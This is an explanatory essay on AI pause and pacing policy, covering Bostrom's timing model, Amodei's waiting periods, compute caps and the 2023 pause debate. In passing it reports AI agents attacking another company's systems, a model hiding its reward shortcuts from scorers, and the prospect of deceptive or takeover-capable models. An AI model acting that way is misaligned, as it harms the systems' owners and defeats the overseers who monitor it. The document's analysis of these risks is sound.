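A more useful model lets people wait while safety work lowers the risk. Let *m*₀ be a person's yearly chance of dying now, which is 2.5%, and *m*₁ the much lower chance after a successful launch. Let *r* be the rate at which safety work shrinks the risk. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the risk of a launch is above (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*). If safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, people should launch once the risk is down to about 19%. If it removes half each year, they should hold out for about 3%. *Optimal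 Timing for Superintelligence* gives these waiting times:

| Risk removed each year | 5% risk today | 20% risk today | 50% risk today | 80% risk today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

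Under Bostrom's model, the best choice at a 50% risk can be a nine-year delay, even though the model gives no weight to future people. If the risk is 80% and nobody can reduce it, the best choice is to launch at once, because waiting achieves nothing and people keep dying. Someone who cared about future generations might never launch in that case. Here too, how much waiting reduces the risk matters more than how high the risk is. Other assumptions change the dates. For example, if people value each later year 3% less than the one before, one recommended wait grows from eight months to 2.6 years.

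Bostrom thinks a pause would do the most good after developers have built an AGI that researchers can study, but before they deploy it widely. His advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". MIRI would object that the first critical try could already have happened by then. Bostrom also says that his models do not by themselves support any particular policy, partly because a badly run pause could backfire.

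The LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* was mostly hostile. Several readers thought that leaving out future people decided the answer in advance. One wrote that someone who assumes the present generation may gamble everything on its own immortality will naturally conclude that it should. Bostrom answered that he was working out what one reasonable moral view implies, not endorsing it as the whole truth. He had done the same in 2003 for the opposite view, on which even very long delays can be worthwhile if they lower the risk of extinction. He added that governments in practice care much more about their present citizens than about people in the distant future.

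That is a fair defense of the exercise, but a 97% threshold covers only part of what people care about. In *Full speed ahead*, Olle Häggström reads the paper as mostly favoring speed, a position he calls "abhorrent" in the present circumstances.

Some objections apply even if only living people count. A few powerful people who controlled a superintelligence might keep everyone else in a servitude worse than death, and the simple model omits this outcome. Medical research without superintelligence might also extend lives. Bostrom accepted that such progress would make it best to wait longer. He included it as a variation on his main model, but a critic wanted him to estimate its probability and directly compare the two routes to longer lives.

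### Risk without consent

The surgery comparison leaves out the patient's consent. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objected in the same discussion that Bostrom's model lets a planner decide whether and when to operate without considering the patient's wishes. Existing people may want their children to have happy lives, want the world not to end, or want to live in a world they understand. Another reader pointed out that many people find the idea of biological immortality repellent.

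The objection leads to an argument for a halt that requires no estimate of costs and benefits. A patient may refuse an operation even if it would raise their life expectancy, and a surgeon who operates anyway has wronged them. Companies that build superintelligence would likewise be imposing a risk on eight billion people who have not agreed to it. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic, accused the laboratories of "gambling with our lives" in a post that drew more than 110 million views. Axios compared the laboratories' estimates to Boeing's head of safety announcing before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. Most passengers would get off the plane without asking how much a delay would lower the risk.

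On this view, someone who expects a halt to cut the risk from 95% to 93% still has a reason to demand one. So does someone who puts the risk at 2.76%, if people would not accept that much risk from a company they had not chosen.

But a halt is also imposed on people who have not agreed to it. A 75-year-old with a fatal illness might gladly take a one-in-ten risk for a cure, and Bostrom notes that the old, the sick and the poor generally have the most to gain from an early launch and are least able to wait. Defenders of a halt can answer that patients may accept a dangerous operation for themselves but not for the rest of the ward. This is a good answer to someone who claims a right to the gamble. It is weaker against the objection that a ban also kills people if it delays a cure, because no policy on superintelligence could have everyone's consent.

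The argument also needs a threshold below which a risk doesn't require consent. Power stations and airliners expose people to slight risks they never individually agreed to, and most people accept this because elected governments set the rules. Estimates of 10% are far above any such threshold, so the argument doesn't need an exact one today. But if governments can consent on people's behalf, a legislature could also vote to go ahead, so the argument supports the October 2025 statement's requirement of public buy-in better than it supports a permanent ban.

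The argument from consent implies that a company should not build without the consent of the people it would put at risk, whatever its rivals do. It gives less guidance to a government whose rivals are also building, because a country can refuse the risk on behalf of its people, but they will still be exposed to it if another country goes ahead.

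## Slowing down without stopping

Some people who fear a catastrophe want something between an immediate halt and a race. One option is a conditional pause, a promise to stop if a model crosses a danger threshold before its developer has adequate safeguards. Another is pacing, which takes effect immediately and slows the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up.

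Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, thinks it would be a blunder to halt AI progress and then resume it in a worse position. With pacing, a society would develop AI faster when its institutions were coping and more slowly when they were not. But he warns that until someone settles what pacing means in practice, opponents will accuse its supporters of wanting things they don't want, and supporters will promise benefits that no actual rule would deliver.

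### A promise to stop later

In October 2023 Holden Karnofsky, then at Open Philanthropy, published *We're Not Ready*, an essay on whether he favored a pause. He put the chance of a world run by misaligned AI above 10% if developers built sufficiently advanced AI soon and on the current path. He thought even decades might not be enough time to prepare. He wrote that if everyone shared his views, governments would stop frontier training, the research behind it, and the production of more chips for it.

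Karnofsky thought the danger was great enough to justify a halt, but most people did not share his view, and he was much less sure about a partial pause that some developers could evade. He therefore promoted responsible scaling policies, which he expected more people to accept. A company with such a policy specifies in advance which abilities would be too dangerous without certain safeguards, and promises to stop if it reaches them before the safeguards are ready. Someone who thinks dangerous AI is far off can accept this because they don't expect it to require a stop for years.

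Anthropic had published the first of these policies a month earlier. (Karnofsky disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president, and he later joined the company.) The policy sorted models into safety levels, based on the rules for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. A level 3 model could substantially help someone cause a catastrophe, or could do some work autonomously. Anthropic promised to pause training or delay release whenever a model reached a level before the safeguards for that level were in place.

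The policy did affect Anthropic's behavior. In May 2025 the company released Claude Opus 4 with level 3 protections because it could not rule out that the model would help people make biological or similar weapons. But about a week earlier it had narrowed that level's security standard so that it no longer covered theft of the model by sophisticated insiders. OpenAI also loosened its framework that spring, reserving the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

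In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew its promise to stop unilaterally. Its new policy separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and provides for regular public reports on risk. Anthropic would consider delaying development if it thought it was leading the race and the risk of catastrophe was significant. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead. Karnofsky defended the change, noting that Anthropic had always kept the right to revise the policy if others did not make similar commitments. That September, Sanders's office cited the 2023 commitment, which Anthropic had already dropped.

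Kaplan's reason resembles Grace's game at a 50% chance of doom, where the best move is to copy the other player. A company can easily promise to pause at a threshold that is still far away. Once it gets there, stopping is expensive and its rivals are usually close to the threshold too. Laws could solve this problem by binding every company at once.

*Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) argues that even a binding rule might fail. Under safety-case-based pacing, a company must argue convincingly that a model won't cause harm or escape human control, and must halt development if outside auditors reject the argument. Westover, who writes for the AI Futures Project, objects that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make such an argument for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Auditors would have to rely on judgments with no principled basis while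 under great pressure to approve, so companies might carry on as before with the auditors' approval.

Westover also compares the rule to driving toward a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, even though the brakes may work less well than expected. A company's discoveries can do harm before it deploys anything, for example if someone steals them. These are good reasons to start slowing down early, but they don't show how much slowing is enough.

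### What the employees asked for

By July 2026, some employees of the leading AI companies were asking for a way to slow down. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), they warned that automated AI research might advance capabilities faster than anyone could understand or control the results. No company or country wanted to slow down alone, and the tools to slow everyone together did not exist. The employees asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

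The 1,386 signatories include Kaplan, Amodei, OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, and Ilya Sutskever, who helped found OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence. Signing did not commit anyone to slowing down. The statement calls for something close to MIRI's off switch because society "may need the option to buy time", and people can want that option whether or not they want to use it. Jasjeet Sekhon, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, thought the tools had to exist before anyone needed them. Sutskever warned that a bad implementation could make things worse.

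Some signatories wanted more than the tools the statement asked for. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the approaching intelligence explosion to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and wrote that people must coordinate to slow the race. The statement is strong evidence that people inside the companies worry about automated research, but weaker evidence that they want to slow that research now.

### Amodei's change of mind

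On September 12, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that the industry must improve its models more slowly. His first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. His second was the incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over a large share of the internet's computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

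He thought that pausing or slowing AI "made little sense" in 2023, because people could not have used the time well. The models of that year could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from today's models about what goes wrong, and that an extra year or two of alignment work before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the risk.

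Karnofsky had reached a different conclusion in 2023. He thought researchers could already learn a huge amount from the models then available, and that nobody could rule out a catastrophe from a modest scale-up. The incidents of 2026 give Amodei's argument some support, since agents that break out of their tasks are much better research subjects than the chatbots of 2023. But a delay in 2023 could have given governments time to build the means to inspect data centers and companies time to improve their security, neither of which required a more capable model.

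In November, Amodei called stopping "both infeasible and undesirable", though his argument could also support stopping now, when current models offer so much to study. He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, its benefits are great, and he believes people can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. This is another conditional pause, and Anthropic would judge whether the condition is met.

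His September plan has three steps, which countries and companies need not take strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators such as METR ongoing access similar to an employee's. They check safety practices, report incidents, and examine how the company trains its models as well as the finished models.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this needs government help, because companies that coordinate on speed may face legal trouble.
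3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Altman agreed within hours and promised the same access at OpenAI, and Musk wrote "Dario is right", as Grech (2026) recounts in *Dario Is Right*. Two days later President Trump called the whole premise a "sick conspiracy". He had already rejected pacing as a gift to China.

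### Five principles for a law

On November 30 Amodei turned the plan into a proposal for legislation. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, names five principles, and Parekh (2026), in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, describes what each would require of companies at or near the frontier:

| Principle | What a company would have to do |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Assess the risks whenever it starts to train a new frontier model or use it internally, and disclose serious incidents |
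| Testing and auditing | Submit models to government or licensed testers; the government could block releases and internal training |
| Embedded evaluators | Give outsiders access similar to an employee's |
| Speed limit | Wait before using a much more capable model to improve later ones |
| Pacing the frontier | Not train or deploy models above certain capability levels without matching gains in safety and security |

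The last principle is a legally binding conditional pause, so it addresses the problem Kaplan described in February. Westover's objection still applies, since someone would have to judge whether the gains in safety match.

The speed limit is newer. Amodei treats recursive self-improvement as a range of activities, from models writing data-filtering code to models designing their successors with no human involvement or understanding. He thinks the far end may be possible soon and would be dangerous for any company to attempt. The law would have to draw a line somewhere in between, and he suggests basing it on time. For an initial period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve the capabilities of future frontier models, and a qualified agency could extend that period substantially.

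### How a waiting period works

annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, works through such a rule. While training a model, a developer saves copies of it, called checkpoints. Before using a checkpoint internally, it sends an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint of the exact weights, and this starts the clock. Until the waiting period ends, staff may use that checkpoint only for safety testing. The developer may go on training the same model during the wait. A whole family of models comes under the rule when any of its checkpoints is substantially more capable than the last model to complete the wait. In an emergency, the auditor could release one named checkpoint early, for example to counter a harmful model that was already causing damage.

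The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90. More capable models may have problems that take longer to appear, such as those that emerge only when many copies work together or a single copy works on a long task.

The wait slows the loop because the new model can't immediately help build its successor, but the delay is shorter than the wait because the previous model still can. Suppose the previous model would take 100 days to develop the successor, and the new model works twice as fast. Without a wait, the new model finishes in 50 days. With a 60-day wait, the previous model completes 60% of the work, and the new model finishes the rest in 20 days. The successor arrives after 80 days, a delay of 30 days. If the new model is only 25% faster than the previous one, the delay is 12 days. In general, a wait of *W* days delays the successor by *W*(1 − 1/*s*) days, where *s* is how many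 times faster the new model works, provided that the previous model alone could not finish within the wait.

These gains add up over successive generations. They are also larger when each model improves greatly on the last, which is when a runaway loop would be most dangerous. A company could get around the rule by releasing many small improvements, unless the law compared each model with the last one to complete its wait, as annawang proposes.

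Anthropic's version lets the new model work on safety and security during the wait. Christiano had expected AI to speed up alignment research along with capabilities research, which would leave the order in which they finish unchanged. Giving safety researchers the best model first helps alignment research slightly more. It also delays the point when a misaligned model could sabotage AI research or train its successor to share its goals. Partly for that reason, the AI Futures Project had suggested a longer wait in August. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues' best guess in *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) was that companies should do AI research only with models that finished training about nine months earlier.

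### Capping the compute

The AI Futures Project's other main idea is to limit how much computing power a company uses to make its models more capable. Automated researchers run on chips and need additional chips for their experiments, so a company that cuts its research compute has fewer of these researchers and runs fewer experiments.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) illustrates this with a company that spends 64% of its compute on capabilities research, 19% on serving customers and 4% on other research, including safety. After the reallocation, capabilities research gets 19%, customers 51% and other research 11%. The company could still sell its existing models and would have more compute to serve them.

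The rule would work in four steps, which Dean and Larsen's longer version sets out:

1. The company logs every job on its chips, with who ran it, on which chips and for how long, and which other jobs it started.
2. AI classifiers and people sort the jobs. Any work that improves capabilities counts toward the cap, even if it also improves safety, as does serving customers whose conversations the company trains on.
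3. The company publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, together with descriptions of a random sample of the projects it did not count toward the cap.
4. An outside auditor checks the figures.

Companies could most obviously cheat by labeling capabilities research as safety work or by doing it on someone else's chips. Dean and Larsen think strong auditing could hold the error to about 6% even if companies tried to evade it. If that means 6% of the company's compute, a company with a 15% cap could reach 21%, still far below 64%. But they say they are not very confident in any detail of the plan, and they concede that the line between capabilities research and other research is hard to define.

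A waiting period needs many of the same mechanisms. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that a company could break almost any limit on AI research by doing the forbidden work on unmonitored chips. An auditor who knows a new model's fingerprint still has to know whether the model is running somewhere else.

Evan Hubinger of Anthropic prefers to block internal use of new models. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, Lifland and Dean (2026) rate compute caps as about equal to deployment lags or slightly better, but would use both if politics allowed. A cap slows research immediately, while a lag has lasting effects on how companies use their newest models.

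### How much time the measures would buy

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated how much Amodei's proposals would delay two milestones, using the AI Futures Project's computer model of how AI speeds up its own development. The first milestone is an AI that matches the best human AI researchers and so fully automates AI research, and the second is an AI that can automate nearly all white-collar work. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same model to estimate the delay to superintelligence.

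| Measure | What it delays | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60–90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| 60–90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days |
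| Six-week delay in pre-training | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 15% cap on compute for capabilities research | Intelligence explosion | About a year |

Lifland's figures are medians of very wide ranges. He assumed the 60-to-90-day wait began in January 2027 and applied to every incremental improvement, which he calls generous. Amodei would apply it only to significantly more capable models, and Congress is unlikely to pass such a law in a month. The estimate for the 14-day wait assumes companies keep to it throughout the period of rapid progress. Larsen and Dean call their figure for the cap, which would also start in January 2027, a rough estimate.

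The six-week delay achieves so little because research continues. Anthropic postponed the pre-training of its next model from November to January, but its researchers can keep improving their methods in the meantime, so a model started in January should be better than one started in November. Lifland thinks the computer model slightly underestimates this delay.

If these estimates are roughly right, Amodei's proposals would not provide the extra year or two he wanted, and only the compute cap comes close. Gould and Bostock conclude that his waiting period would provide about four months. That could still matter if safety research is as productive as in Gan's model, but there the laboratory spends all its computing power on safety. When a company waits 60 days, its older models continue capabilities research.

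The estimates also assume that AI can do most of the work of improving AI. If Narayanan is right that people will remain essential to the parts of research that are hard to specify, progress will be slower with or without a rule. The waiting period would then gain less time, but the need for that time would also be less urgent.

### Too little, or in the wrong order

Lifland called Amodei's second essay a step in the right direction and supported risk assessments, mandatory testing and embedded evaluators. He also thought the government should be able to block training and releases, even though its judgments would be contested. He did not trust companies to weigh risks to the public against their own benefits.

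Amodei writes that, with the right choices, people can make the risks "very small". Lifland reads him as thinking that a slowdown in the United States alone could probably achieve this. Lifland thinks the slowdown would have to last many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so the country would need an international agreement. He wants the government to pause AI research as soon as possible while it seeks one, and to resume only if China seems determined to race, and then as slowly as it safely can. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) argues that the United States would give up little by pacing because it has about nine times as much AI compute as China. That advantage would make a domestic slowdown safer, but the slowdown might still be too short.

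Amodei and Lifland therefore agree that automated research is dangerous and that developers should use waiting periods, but they disagree about how long alignment will take. This was also the main disagreement between Christiano and Yudkowsky in 2022. Christiano has since changed his position. According to Field, he did not call for a halt at the Toronto event. But in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that month, he called for a pause until alignment and security were much better, as Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time*. He now thinks AI might take over within 6 to 12 months, which leaves little time to use the early warnings he was counting on in 2022.

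Olle Häggström had compared Amodei's first essay to slowing from 90 to 50 kilometers an hour while driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he changes the 50 to 85 and repeats that the driver needs to stop the car. He optimistically assumes that six more generations of Anthropic's models will pass before the technology becomes critically dangerous. Six 14-day waits total 84 days, and the actual delay would be shorter because the older models keep working during the waits.

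### Who benefits from a slower pace

Other critics doubt Amodei's motives. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who rejects Yudkowsky's argument that superintelligence would kill everyone, called the proposed slowdown "precalculatedly abortive" in the title of his September essay. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) grants that Amodei probably believes what he writes, but argues that all his proposals benefit Anthropic, which was winning the race at the time. Karpf notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling Anthropic's shares to the public, which the company did in November.

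The charge is plausible for some of the proposals. If every company slows down equally, the leader stays ahead, and a testing requirement adds the least work for a company that already tests. But a company that slows down alone can lose ground. Amodei points out that the American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week training delay could therefore erase much of any lead Anthropic has while doing little to postpone dangerous AI. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, and it is moving more than 100 additional technical staff to safety and security.

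Karpf's more specific objection is to the embedded evaluators. Bank supervisors can do their work inside banks because governments require it and can impose severe fines. Evaluators who depend on the company for access, and perhaps for money, might end up like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books. They would also earn far less than the people they were checking and might hope to join them. Amodei's November essay partly answers this, since he wants the law to require evaluators at every frontier company and the government to have the power to block a model. Those measures would not settle who pays the evaluators or whether they would risk offending companies they might want to work for.

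Amodei also opposes a federal law that would prevent states from passing stricter ones, and he wants companies to stay liable for harm they cause by carelessness even if they comply with the rules. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with both positions, which are hard to explain as attempts to benefit Anthropic. He objects to Anthropic's whole strategy of staying at the frontier so that others will copy its safety practices, because this also pushes them to build superintelligence faster. Amodei concedes that being ahead accelerates the field but thinks Anthropic's record justifies it, whereas Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's practices woefully inadequate.

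Anthropic's own 14-day waiting period is less than a quarter of the minimum Amodei recommends for everyone. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) attributes the gap to pressure from investors and rivals. Amodei says the company may lengthen the wait, and that it will extend the training delay if its safety work is not far enough along by January. But he calls these steps experiments, and Anthropic could abandon them as it abandoned its promise to pause.

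## Arguments that a pause would make things worse

Some people who fear a catastrophe from AI oppose pausing it because they think a pause would make the catastrophe more likely. In September 2023 Ben West of the Center for Effective Altruism, a nonprofit, hosted a debate on the question on the Effective Altruism Forum. Scott Alexander summed it up on his blog in Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*. Everyone involved thought AI was dangerous, but they disagreed about what a pause was, whether one could work and whether it would help. Alexander sorted their positions into five groups:

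| Position | What it asks for | Main weakness, by Alexander's account |
|---|---|---|
| Simple pause | A stop of six months or somewhat longer, starting now | Companies need about that long to prepare their next model anyway, and progress then resumes in a jump |
| Surgical pause | A stop just before AI becomes dangerous, no longer than the lead over rivals | Nobody may know when that is, or how long the lead is |
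| Regulatory pause | A stop until a regulator can vet new models | A deceptive AI might fool the regulator |
| Total stop | No frontier development at all | Other countries, better algorithms and better chips wear it down |
| No pause | Progress at the current rate | No extra time for alignment research |

Nobody defended the simple pause, although many of the participants had signed the open letter that asked for one.

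Nora Belrose, then an interpretability researcher at EleutherAI, argued against every kind of pause in *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023). She thought a worldwide pause very unlikely, and argued that a partial one would cut researchers off from stronger models, set up a sudden jump in ability later, and shift the work to less careful people. In a later edit, she said she would oppose even a worldwide pause because enforcing it could lead to permanent tyranny. In the rule for when a halt is worthwhile, her arguments are reasons to assign a higher value to *b*, the harm that a failed halt does, or *p*₁, the risk that remains if the halt holds.

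### Research cut off from stronger models

Alignment researchers learn by trying a method on a model, seeing what goes wrong and correcting it. Belrose argued that a pause would confine them to systems no stronger than GPT-4, which she thought they could already align pretty well. She pointed to the years before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, when researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to study and worked mostly on theory. MIRI led much of that work and has since called it largely a failure. Belrose expected a pause to bring those conditions back, and mistaken ideas to become orthodox because nobody could test them.

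Her confidence in alignment rested on what she called the white box argument. Developers can read and change every weight in a neural network, whereas nobody can observe most of what happens in a child's brain. She thought gradient descent was almost impossible to trick because it moves all the weights in whatever direction improves the score. Training would almost surely weaken a secret plan to kill people, she argued, because the plan would not help the model please its raters.

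Google's accidental penalty counts against this argument, because the model kept taking shortcuts but stopped mentioning many of them. Gradient descent can adjust every weight, but it strengthens whatever scores well, including misbehavior that the scorers miss.

David Manheim, who argued for a regulatory pause, concluded from the debate that the two sides differed far more in their predictions than in their values. People optimistic about alignment opposed pausing. Alexander thought a lot depended on whether better models make alignment research easier, and the few researchers he had asked still had plenty of work to do with GPT-4.

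Events since then support Belrose on that question. The experiments on written reasoning in 2025 and 2026 needed models that reason at length before they answer, the first of which OpenAI released in September 2024. Researchers have also learned things about misalignment from agents that attack another company's systems that they could not have learned from a chatbot. But these incidents make the objection much weaker against a pause that starts now, because researchers already have strong models whose misbehavior nobody knows how to prevent reliably. A surgical pause avoids most of the problem by waiting for such models, but a halt lasting decades does not, since researchers would eventually learn what they could from the models they had.

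### The jump when a pause ends

A compute overhang is unused computing power that builds up during a pause and could allow a sudden jump in AI capabilities when the pause ends. Belrose attributes almost all the risk of catastrophic misalignment to sudden jumps, because they leave no time to notice a fault and correct it. On this view, Yudkowsky's worry about the first critical try becomes an argument against pausing, although Yudkowsky thinks there would be a first critical try even if progress were slow.

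In 2023 Belrose assumed that the computing power a dollar buys would keep doubling every two and a half years, a 16-fold increase in ten years. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts recent growth at 49% a year, which would be about 54-fold in ten years. Total computing power grows faster still, because companies are also spending more. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the world's AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year.

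Better algorithms and training data also reduce the compute needed to reach a given ability. *The Closing Window* (2026) reports estimates of this reduction ranging from threefold to 60-fold a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold, with a likely range of twofold to 50-fold, and calls the evidence shoddy.

If a two-year pause banned only training runs larger than today's, companies could use their new chips to serve customers, then switch them to training the day the pause ended. If capacity kept growing 2.6-fold a year and efficiency threefold, the compute effectively available for training would grow by (2.6 × 3)², or about 61 times, during the pause. That is close to the ratio between the compute used to train GPT-4 and GPT-3. With Epoch AI's best guess for efficiency, the increase would be about 680 times.

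If governments also froze the stock of chips and restricted research into better methods, some progress would probably continue. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* estimates that algorithms improve about 1.6-fold a year when data and model size stay the same. That rate can stand in for the progress the restrictions fail to stop. After two years, the jump would be 1.6², or about 2.6 times.

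Regulators could release either backlog in stages. But once the pause ends, chips and methods start improving at their usual rate again, about 7.8-fold a year, so part of each stage only offsets new growth and doesn't reduce the backlog.

| | Pause limits training size only | Pause also limits chips and research |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in computing capacity | 2.6× | None |
| Yearly growth in efficiency | 3× | 1.6× |
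| Jump available after two years | 61× | 2.6× |
| Time to clear it if the limit triples every three months | 21 months | 5 months |
| Time to clear it if the limit doubles every three months | Nearly 6 years | 16 months |

Belrose claimed that phasing out a pause could not fully solve the problem, because companies would still gain legal access to compute faster than they would have without a pause. For example, a limit that triples every quarter rises 81-fold in a year, about ten times the normal rate, while a slower release turns a two-year pause into nearly eight years of regulation. She also doubted that politicians would keep to any careful schedule.

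The jump in the first case contains no more progress than those two years would have brought anyway, but it comes all at once. Whether this is more dangerous depends on where the risk comes from. In Gan's model of a single laboratory, a one-year pause at the start of the last 18 months of development lowers the chance of catastrophe by almost five percentage points, even if safety research achieves nothing. The laboratory restarts with more compute and passes through the later stages faster, so it spends less time with dangerous models in use. A pause that begins after about the thirteenth month raises the risk, because the laboratory spends the pause with a more dangerous model. But Gan assumes that the danger of training a stronger model depends on how far ability rises, not how fast. Belrose believes the opposite, and Gan agrees that if she is right, the catch-up after a pause could add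 risk.

A limit on training size might itself slow research, in which case the first pause would store up a gain of less than 61 times. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes that researchers need compute to run experiments, and its model implies that if compute grows half as fast, so does the length of the tasks AI can complete. But *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) counted how many past innovations could still have been discovered under various limits, and concluded that limits on compute alone were unlikely to slow progress much. Some methods also give larger gains at larger scale. Epoch AI describes an experiment in which the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6 times as efficient as an older design in small training runs and 26 times as efficient in runs 30 times larger. A company could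 find such a method in small experiments during a pause and get most of the benefit when it did its first large run afterwards.

The overhang is therefore a serious objection to the 2023 letter and to any pause that only limits training. Karnofsky worried in *We're Not Ready* that governments would adopt this kind of pause, banning large training runs but not better algorithms or more chips, and that progress afterward might be extraordinarily fast. The objection is much weaker against the halt MIRI wants, which would cap chips and forbid publishing research into more efficient methods. No government has imposed a pause, so nobody has seen an overhang of this kind released. Anthropic's six-week delay in pre-training is a tiny example of the mechanism.

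### When only the careful stop

If careful developers obey a pause and careless ones do not, the careless ones catch up. A surgical pause is meant to limit this loss by starting only when dangerous AI is close and ending before the lead is gone. If the West is on the verge of dangerous AI and China is two years from it, the West can stop for slightly less than two years and still be first. Alexander conceded that nobody might know when dangerous AI is close or how large the lead is, and that he was pleading for some strategy more than offering a worked-out plan.

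*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) calculates how long a leader could stop before a rival caught up. The rival advances through its own research and by picking up knowledge from the leader. Once the leader stops, the rival has less left to pick up as it gets closer. If the rival's own research proceeds at a steady speed, and it was getting a share *d* of its progress from the leader when the leader stopped, catching up takes −ln(1 − *d*)/*d* times its original lag. A rival six months behind that was getting half its progress from the leader needs a little over eight months, and one that was getting 80% needs about a year.

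Gan put the share *d* at 81% by working back from the AI Futures Project's judgment that a rival about six months behind would need about a year. Epoch AI found that the best openly available model is six to seven months behind in hacking ability, which gives the six-month lag some support, but the 81% is still a guess.

In Gan's simulation, the chance of a catastrophe somewhere in the world is 80% if both countries race, 29% if the leader alone pauses for a year to do safety research, and 27% if both pause. A lone pause therefore brings almost all the benefit of a joint one, provided it ends before the rival catches up. This result depends on two generous assumptions, that safety research is highly productive and that the first country to finish development ends the danger from the other. Gan also found that two gentler rules, a monthly limit on risk and a requirement to do research with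 older models, made the leader's own AI safer but raised the risk for the world, because they slow the leader late in development, when a rival can catch up with a very capable system.

The objection therefore applies to long pauses by one country or company. It fits the Sanders–Casar bill, which binds only people under American law, better than the treaty that PauseAI and MIRI want, but people often use it against both. Astral Codex Ten Podcast's *Every Debate On Pausing AI* (2026) opens with a supporter proposing a mutual and enforceable agreement with China, and an opponent interrupting to say that America can't pause unilaterally. Amodei, however, treats the two differently. In *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*, Betz (2026) reported on December 7 that Amodei would support a pause if it were global, verifiable and included China, but that he warned against the United States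 stopping alone.

In the 2023 debate, supporters also described a national pause as a stop-gap that would lead to stronger international rules. Belrose replied that a global pause would not necessarily follow, and asked whether a national pause alone would be worse than no pause. Lifland's answer in 2026 is to pause, negotiate, and resume slowly if China refuses. If Gan's estimate of a year is about right, the negotiators would have to finish within that time, which is very fast for an arms treaty.

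The companies have mostly behaved as the objection predicts, and Anthropic gave up its promise to stop alone, because its rivals were racing. The delays at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 are too short to show whether a company that stops alone falls behind its rivals.

### Secret and foreign projects

Belrose predicted that a pause in some Western countries would move development instead of ending it. Illegal laboratories would work remotely on hardware abroad, and the least cautious researchers would join companies in countries without a pause, perhaps without leaving home. Governments outside the pause would spend more to get ahead. Legal laboratories would look for loopholes in the definition of a frontier model, for example by using fewer parameters more efficiently. A limit of 10²⁵ operations would not have covered DeepSeek's V3, which used less compute than that but matched GPT-4 on a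 standard test.

A foreign project could proceed openly. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that the world's largest AI data center has computing capacity equivalent to 1.5 million H100 chips, and that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7% of that. At full speed, the Huawei site would still perform 10²⁵ operations in little more than a day. China's shortage of chips limits how far it could get ahead during an American pause, but does not stop it from training the models that the pause would forbid.

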